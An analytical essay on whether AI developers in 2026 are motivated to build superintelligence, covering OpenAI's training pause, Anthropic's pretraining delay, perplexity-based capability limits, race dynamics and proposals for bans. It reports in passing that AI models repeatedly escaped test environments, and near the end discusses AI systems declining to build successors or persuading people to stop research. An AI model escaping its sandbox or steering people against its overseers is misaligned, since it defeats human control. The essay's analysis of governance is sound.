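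OpenAI's choice to sacrifice advanced training before products is weak evidence that it had a higher priority than superintelligence, because the products were not what had gone wrong. Even a developer with no reluctance to build superintelligence would have good reason to stop training a model that kept escaping, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke new laws. OpenAI's condition for resuming also suggests that it wanted to continue, since the condition concerned better safeguards, not whether to build such models at all.

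OpenAI paused the training run by its own choice. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the industry to slow down, but Donald Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". No government shut down the run, so the pause was not what Chalmers calls active prevention.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in Amodei's second essay on the pace of AI that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January, according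 to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

No accident forced the delay, so it is better evidence of reluctance than OpenAI's September pause. But Anthropic had accidents too, disclosing over the summer that its models had escaped three times from outside companies' test environments. 北京商报 reported that by late September Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

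Anthropic added to these measures in the November essay. It would move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team and replace some outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

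Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. METR's researchers, whom Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as in twelve weeks of 2025.

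Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence because other news may have moved it. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, so it did not have to worry that the announcement would put off buyers in the offering.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the pause was safety-washing. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be moving its time and computing power to the later stages of their training, as it normally would. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The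 outside evaluators Anthropic has let in could settle the question more reliably, if it allows them to publish what they find.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

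A 42-day delay in pretraining can set Anthropic back by much less than 42 days because the company did not stop its other research. While the large run is on hold, researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models with help from AI agents. Pretraining can then use what they have learned, so the model comes out later but better than it would have been in November.

The 14-day wait received less attention but may matter more. Lifland calculates that if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike the pretraining delay, which happens once, the wait applies each time a new model could help build the next one, so it slows the process that I. J. Good described. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment and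 has not promised to keep it throughout the period Lifland considers.

A measure can hurt a company considerably without much changing when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic might lose customers during a six-week delay even if the industry as a whole hardly slowed down. But if the delay sets back the company's research by only a few days, as Lifland estimates, the harm to Anthropic is also smaller than one might expect from a six-week delay.

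Roger Dearnaley, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, replied that "this isn't just a delay" and pointed out that Anthropic was taking several other costly steps, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety and protecting its weights better. That is a good reason not to judge the company by the two-to-three-day figure alone. Researchers who work on safety are not building products or stronger models, so the company loses more of that work the longer they stay. The better security is weaker evidence of reluctance, because any company would want to stop competitors from stealing its most valuable property.

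The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. The pause in releases costs Anthropic revenue but does little by itself to delay superintelligence, because the company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, subject to the 14-day wait.

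### Why Anthropic won't stop alone

A six-week delay fits Amodei's view that stopping altogether is "infeasible and undesirable" unless safe AI proves impossible, because Anthropic still trains the model after the delay.

Dearnaley defended the position with some rough numbers. In this example, AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if another developer does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, stopping alone would lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 67 per cent to 60 per cent.

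The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its rivals more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic rushed them enough to lower their own chance of a good outcome from 60 to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be 60 per cent with or without Anthropic. Nobody knows these figures well enough to say whether Anthropic has that effect. But anyone who accepts Dearnaley's numbers can fear the technology a great deal and still decide to build it.

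Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, whereas Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home could achieve most of that reduction. Lifland shares Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, and their disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is.

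### "Rather never build superintelligence"

OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. It is the most direct statement of reluctance to build superintelligence that the leaders of a major developer have made. The year before, OpenAI had publicly described itself as a superintelligence research company before anything else.

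But in the statement, Altman and Brockman only rank a world without superintelligence above one in which people have lost control to it. They could still prefer controllable superintelligence to both. They also leave out the choice developers usually say they face, between building the technology themselves and leaving it to somebody less careful. A company might sincerely prefer that nobody build uncontrollable superintelligence and still take large risks of losing control to beat a rival it trusts even less.

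The first of the essay's two principles is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

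In its first principle, OpenAI assumes that superintelligence will exist. AI far smarter than people would already be superintelligence in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI proposes to limit how far it surpasses them. OpenAI's reason is that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This sounds close to Chalmers's AI++, which would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. OpenAI may therefore want superintelligence in the ordinary sense but be disinclined, for now, to build what Chalmers meant by the word.

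Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That goes slightly too far. OpenAI has said what kind of evidence should decide the first threshold, which is more specific than anything in its 2023 statements. In October it had also promised, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to publish concrete proposals for pacing that would combine agreements among laboratories with government action. But Faisal found no mention of government involvement in the November essay. OpenAI's rule has no numerical threshold and no enforcer, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the company had broken it.

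OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. This is reasonable, but it makes the limit another commitment that depends on rivals agreeing to it. The essay leaves open whether OpenAI would observe the limit alone if they refuse.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Limiting a model's capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, such as a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better.

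To calculate the score, a developer looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity of a text with *N* tokens is the average of −log *p* over those tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

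On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of what modern AI can do draws on the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data. He therefore wanted developers to compare their progress by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He also published some of OpenAI's scores, which he admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. A company that cared only about winning would have kept the scores to itself, so publishing them is modest evidence that OpenAI has other aims too.

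GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model with the mathematics results, and OpenAI expects the further abilities at a perplexity close to 2.

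These small differences would make a limit based on perplexity difficult to set. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, and the step from the mathematical model to the top of the next range is only 0.06. The limit would have to be accurate to about a hundredth, but changing the test text could easily shift a model's score by more than that.

OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Outsiders can't check them, and other companies can't run the same test unless OpenAI gives them the code. If it did, their models might train on it and score better than they should. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so averages per token are hard to compare.

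Perplexity also doesn't measure some of what makes models useful. A model that reasons at length before it answers can solve harder problems, but Pachocki acknowledges that this doesn't lower its perplexity. Two systems with the same score could therefore have very different abilities. OpenAI wants to limit how smart AI becomes "relative to people", but a perplexity score doesn't show how a model compares with human intelligence. Somebody would have to decide separately how far above people each score would place a model.

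The measure still has one important advantage over counting chips. Better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same computing power, so a limit on the size of training runs would allow more capable models every year. A perplexity limit would account for that improvement. A METR staff member made this point in a comment included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz thought it was a good candidate to be one of several such measures.

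### Limits that a government could enforce

Amodei's proposals differ from OpenAI's mainly in that he names an enforcer. He wants a law under which the government could block a company from training a model, releasing it, or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models and stage cyberattacks to check how well the weights were protected.

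He also specifies that a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve later models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and that an agency could make the wait much longer. Lifland's model suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are far longer than Anthropic's voluntary measures would achieve, but much shorter than Lifland wants.

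To block a model, an official would have to show that its safeguards were inadequate. Lifland expects constant disputes over this because the science of assessing a model's risks is immature. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure more easily. He still thinks the government should be able to block models, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

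So far the American government has relied on voluntary measures. The White House accord of September 2026 only encouraged developers to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had already done. Amodei welcomed the government's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A voluntary accord can't stop a company that wants to continue, but it could help companies that want to slow down, because evaluators inside several laboratories could tell each company whether the others had paused.

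### Doubts among the staff

Some pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States to develop ways of governing AI before its development outran human control, according to Enterprise DNA's *1,178 AI Staff Urge the US to Build a Slowdown Mechanism*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI development, as quoted by The AI Daily Brief.

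The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. These are some of the people who decide how fast their companies go, so the letter was more than a protest by staff against their managers. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down together, which suggests that they did not think they could safely or profitably do so alone, but they did not refuse to build. About a quarter of them withheld their names, and some of those may have had stronger doubts than their employers liked.

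An outright refusal to work on stronger models would be clearer evidence of reluctance. A few dissenters would make little difference, because a company can replace them, and those who resign leave the work to colleagues with fewer doubts. But if a large share of the most skilled researchers refused, a company could lose much of its ability to build superintelligence, even if its chief executive still wanted to build it.

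## What the cases show about motive

All seven developers were still working on more capable models at the end of 2026, despite the pauses and their staff's doubts. Each has acted in ways consistent with aiming to build superintelligence. They differ in how easily an ordinary business motive would explain the same conduct and in how much reluctance they have shown.

| Developer | Conduct that best fits the aim | Ordinary explanation | Clearest sign of reluctance |
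|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Made an automated AI researcher a top goal, with target dates | Faster research also improves products | Paused training of its newest models in September 2026 |
| SSI | Refused to sell early products, or the company | Founders wanted freedom to do research, or a higher price | None, though Sutskever is less sure about a straight shot |
| Meta | Built capacity early in case superintelligence comes soon | Spare capacity helps to sell advertising | Its AI chief's warning about losing control |
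| Google DeepMind | Its founders set out to build AGI in 2010 | Since 2023, Google has had to protect its search business | Hassabis's support for a pause that everyone joins |
| Anthropic | Used most of its compute for something other than serving customers | Research leads to future products | Delayed pretraining without an incident |
| Microsoft | Formed a superintelligence team once its contract allowed | It wanted to depend less on OpenAI | Rejects unbounded, highly autonomous systems |
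| SpaceXAI | Kept funding frontier AI at a heavy loss | Musk may have been rescuing his own company | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter |

SSI has the clearest motive but has shown outsiders the least evidence that it can build superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have much stronger claims to being able to build it, but their large businesses would also explain most of what they do. Capacity matters for Chalmers's argument because disinclination concerns people who are able to build superintelligence. OpenAI comes closest to combining a clear aim with obvious capacity, because it has declared superintelligence a goal and has a measured programme for automating AI research.

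Treating a company's acts as separate pieces of evidence about its motive can overstate the evidence, because the acts are often related. Suppose a company hires famous researchers, signs a chip contract and builds a data centre, and that each act is 1.5 times as likely from a company that wants superintelligence as from one that doesn't. If the acts were independent, an observer who started at even odds would become about 77 per cent confident that the company wants superintelligence. But any company that has decided to train better models, for whatever reason, needs researchers, chips and buildings. After the first act, the other two therefore add little evidence, and the observer's confidence should stay close to 60 per cent.

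### Whether the words still mean anything

The companies' declarations might be marketing, or their terms might have lost their meaning, as some executives have said of "AGI". Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term", because people define it in different ways. Amodei had already replaced it with "powerful AI", and Nadella had mocked companies that announce their own AGI milestones.

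Executives can stop using the term "AGI" without giving up the aim. Amodei's preferred term, "powerful AI", describes a more capable system than many definitions of AGI do. Executives can also adopt a term without changing their plans, and "superintelligence" has become much easier to adopt.

Donald Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) in late September. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

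The new name applies to a system regardless of how capable it is. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order uses it for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, so a spam filter probably qualifies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A week after that deadline, Giella was still quoting the original definition.

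California's governor, Gavin Newsom, resisted the change and ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or come close. But TechSpot reports that Musk and Zuckerberg have started using Trump's term. An executive who talks about super intelligence in late 2026 could therefore be stating an aim, describing a chatbot or trying to please the president.

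The order cannot explain the most important declarations, though, because they came before it. SSI took its name in June 2024, Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence, and Zuckerberg wrote his memo in June 2025. Commercial motives explain any exaggeration in these declarations better than politics does.

The amount companies spend on researchers and computers is the best evidence that they don't talk about superintelligence only to seem ambitious, because that spending doesn't depend on the label. Meta would have had to pay as much for OpenAI's researchers if it had called its new division Advanced Products.

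Spending on researchers and data centres does not by itself show that a developer is pursuing AGI or superintelligence, because building chatbots requires both too. An observer still needs the developer's statements to know what the money is for.

Some statements avoid the ambiguity of the word "superintelligence" by describing a system instead of naming it. Examples are OpenAI's automated AI researcher, Amodei's "country of geniuses" and Wang's system a thousand times smarter than people. A rough test for ambiguous statements is to replace the word with the name of a current product. Zuckerberg's promise that 2026 would be a big year for delivering personal superintelligence still makes sense if he meant the Muse assistant, but his worry that a self-improving system might outweigh everyone else combined makes no sense as a comment about Muse. By this test, some of the statements are marketing,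 but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each also described something close to superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

### Racing because others race

Developers might be building superintelligence only because their rivals are. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell of this table shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B. The numbers are invented.

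| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather slow down together, which gives them 3 each, than race together, which gives them 1 each. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who saw both developers racing might wrongly conclude that they preferred a race to a joint slowdown.

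A promise from B to slow down wouldn't help, because A does best by racing even if it is certain that B will slow down. But suppose a government took 2 points from any developer that raced. Depending on what B did, A would then get 2 or −1 by racing and 3 or 0 by slowing down, so both developers would slow down.

The only change in the second table is that each developer thinks winning the race alone would be worse than slowing down together, perhaps because its leaders fear losing control of a system they built in a hurry.

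| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still race if it expects B to race, but it should slow down if it expects B to slow down. With these numbers, A does better by slowing down whenever it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, even without a penalty for racing. Two developers in this position could race for years just because neither trusted the other.

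Which table is more accurate depends partly on what developers fear. A developer that mainly fears an accident with its own system has little to gain from winning alone, as in the second table. A developer that is confident it can control its own system, and mainly fears what a rival would do with one, would still want to win, as in the first table.

Executives' public statements fit the second table better. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, even if it somewhat reduced growth. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading start-ups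 could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation.

In July, staff of these companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The developers in the second table lack this common knowledge. Each may privately want to slow down, but that changes nothing until each knows that the others do too, and knows that the others know it.

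A developer risks little, however, by saying "I will if you will" when nobody expects the others to agree. The offer can also be good strategy, because a joint slowdown could preserve a leader's position. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Altman and Musk, whose companies were not clearly ahead, responded favourably, but a company that is behind may welcome anything that slows the leader. All three had selfish reasons to support the idea, so their support is weak evidence of what they would do if the others agreed.

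Developers' willingness to be checked is slightly better evidence. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could provide some of the missing assurance. The agreement that executives signed at the White House in September provides less, partly because rivals may never see the results of the evaluations. TechSpot notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no stated penalty for breaking a deal that Trump called "morally binding".

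Assurance that rivals will slow down is also harder to get when there are more than two developers. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to slow down, and the arrangement fails if even one keeps racing. The chance that all five slow down is only about 33 per cent. Huamani reported that some tech leaders also objected to the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, and any such slowdown would also have to include Chinese developers.

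Rivalry probably explains much of the developers' speed, but not why they started. Hassabis and his co-founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few others were trying. OpenAI's founders did want to counter DeepMind, but they also expected enormous benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, a reason that would still apply if Anthropic had no competitors. Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts this potential more than he argues for it. Amodei's enthusiasm may be partly a convention, but his history in biology gives some reason to think it is sincere.

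A motive that depends on rivals still counts in Chalmers's argument, because developers need enough motivation to build superintelligence in their actual circumstances, which include competitors. The objection does show that this motivation could disappear quickly. If the second table is right and developers came to trust one another, they might all stop without any of them changing its mind about superintelligence, which would be disinclination in Chalmers's sense. If the first table is right, they would need someone to impose a penalty to make them stop, and that would be active prevention even if they had asked for it.

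### Enough motivation and eagerness

Someone can be reluctant to build superintelligence and still be motivated enough to do it. The same evidence can bear very differently on whether they are reluctant and whether they are motivated enough, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Before seeing whether a developer builds, an observer might think there is a 50 per cent chance that it has enough motivation to do so. In this example, a developer with enough motivation is 95 per cent likely to build, and one with too little is 5 per cent likely to, perhaps because it drifts into the work. Out of 100 possible developers of each kind, 95 of the first and 5 of the second would build. If the observer then sees the developer building, the probability that it has enough motivation rises from 50 per cent to 95 per cent.

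An observer might also start from even odds on whether a developer is eager or reluctant. Suppose an eager developer is 95 per cent likely to build, and a reluctant one is 85 per cent likely because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. Seeing the developer build then raises the probability that it is eager to 95 out of 180, or about 53 per cent, so the observer learns almost nothing about eagerness, even though the same conduct nearly settled the question of motivation.

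This is why a developer's fears can be sincere and still make no difference to what it builds. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected superintelligence to leave humanity permanently without power. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but thought nobody could stop it, and he was still helping to build superintelligence. Teslo does not name him, so the story can only illustrate the attitude. Wang gave a similar warning on the record. While running Meta's attempt to build superintelligence, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Giella reported in November.

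Conduct that would be unusual for an eager developer is more useful evidence of motive. Suppose that a reluctant developer has a 30 per cent chance of delaying a large training run when no accident has forced it to, and an eager one has a 10 per cent chance. An observer who initially thought the developer 53 per cent likely to be eager would lower that estimate to about 27 per cent after seeing such a delay. Anthropic's delay is roughly this kind of evidence. It makes it less likely that the company is simply eager, but hardly changes the probability that the company is motivated enough to continue, because it intends to start the run in January.

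The first calculation treats the developers' present conduct as if it were the act of building superintelligence, but outsiders have so far seen only the pursuit of it. A company could sincerely pursue superintelligence for years, profit from each model along the way and still refuse to take the last step. If, for example, companies willing to finish are 95 per cent likely to behave as today's developers do, and companies that would stop short are 60 per cent likely to, seeing that behaviour raises the probability of willingness to finish from 50 per cent to only 61 per cent.

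The 95 per cent figure applies to motivation for the work developers are doing now, and the evidence about the final steps is much weaker. Chalmers's remark that people may become disinclined as the event draws closer is compatible with everything the developers have done since 2023. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people and Microsoft's rejection of unbounded systems suggest where some of them might stop. SSI's current work is better evidence about the final steps, because a company that has promised not to sell anything short of superintelligence gains little from stopping early, unless it changes its plan.

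### Public opinion and active prevention

Most of the public seems less keen on developing superintelligence than the developers are. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released at about the same time, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation.

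The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. The 64 per cent also includes both people who would never accept superhuman AI and people who are reluctant at most, since they would accept it under the right conditions.

Members of the public can't build superintelligence, so their opinion matters mainly if it leads governments to stop people who want to build it, which would be active prevention rather than disinclination. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Trump's administration has instead wanted to keep the American lead over China.

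Investors could also stop a developer by withholding money, and staff could do so by refusing to do the work. If enough researchers refused, that would count as disinclination, because they are among the people whose capacity is being considered.

Developers' conduct therefore can't rule out every motivational defeater. The best reply is that the argument doesn't require every developer to be motivated, since a few are enough unless somebody stops them.

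### Survival by refusal

Philosophers have written more about a ban than about a simple lack of desire. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. The science might prove too hard, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper calls the ban a "cultural plateau".

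A cultural plateau is closer to active prevention than to disinclination. Cappelen and colleagues' examples are agreements between governments, controls on chips, and a strong taboo like the one against human cloning. The taboo comes closest to disinclination, because people who have absorbed it may no longer want to do the research. In a footnote, they also consider AI progress struggling because of a lack of funding and norms among researchers, but they leave open whether that would be a technical or a cultural plateau. Researchers who don't want to continue are therefore only a borderline case in their four stories.

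They see three obstacles to a ban, and all of them are about motivation in some way:

- People don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence.
- Governments and laboratories are strongly tempted to build it anyway. AI has valuable commercial uses, and engineers enjoy making more powerful systems for its own sake. As people come to depend on AI, giving it up also becomes harder.
- Even if everyone agreed that the risk was too high, each developer would get the rewards of success while the whole world shared the danger, so each would have a reason to continue.

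To illustrate the lack of agreement, they quote Amodei's April 2024 interview, in which he said, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." He described the evidence for danger as a line on a graph that "weirdos like me" believed in. By September 2026 he was convinced that developers must slow down. His change of mind shows that a leading developer's motives can shift within two and a half years as the technology improves, though it isn't evidence of a global consensus.

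Cappelen and colleagues describe three possible routes to a ban. In the first, people decide after careful reflection that the technology is too dangerous, or powerful groups ban it to protect their own position. In the second, AI systems persuade people to stop. In the third, accidents frighten the world into agreement and give governments an obvious moment to act together. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes and cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and nobody has banned cars or all polluting machines.

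An accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI agents clearly caused the accidents of 2026, but the accidents were small by this standard, and OpenAI treated them as something it could fix. It paused, added safeguards and planned to resume. Cappelen and colleagues had expected the temptation to see an accident's cause as a fault that could be removed.

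Two other philosophers, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that anger over lost jobs might lead to a ban more readily than an accident would. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt it. In their reply to critics, they note that workers' resistance to automation has usually only delayed it, as with the Luddites in the English textile industry. And if protests led only Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue, and their faster economic growth would give European governments a reason to lift the ban.

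*AI Survival Stories* shows how different guesses affect the chance that AI destroys humanity, without giving a single estimate of how likely a ban is. One imaginary person, a "cultural plateau fan", thinks a ban is the most promising of the four ways to survive, but gives it only a 30 per cent chance if the science proves possible. With that person's other guesses, the chance of destruction is about 48 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent if there were no prospect of a ban. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that even an unlikely ban can matter a great deal.

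The time frames also differ. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity can survive for thousands of years, so a ban that collapsed after five centuries would count as a failure. Chalmers argues only that superintelligence will come within a few centuries unless something prevents it (a "defeater"), and the same ban would be a very effective defeater over that period. Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about a permanent ban are therefore weaker reasons to expect superintelligence soon.

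### Whether AI systems would want successors

In the later stages of Chalmers's argument, AI systems may make the choice instead of today's developers. Cappelen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argued in 2023 that AI systems would not want to improve themselves because they would face the problem people face now: a more capable successor might not share their goals, and they might be unable to control it. If a ban came about through AI persuasion, these systems would also convince people to stop the research.

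An AI that knew how to give its successor its own goals would not have this worry, so success in alignment research could remove one reason for AI systems to refuse. A system that cared only about finishing its current task might also have no preference about successors.

OpenAI's figures on its own research show that AI agents already do much of the work of improving AI when people tell them to. This is weak evidence about what a more independent system would choose, because developers train their agents to follow instructions.
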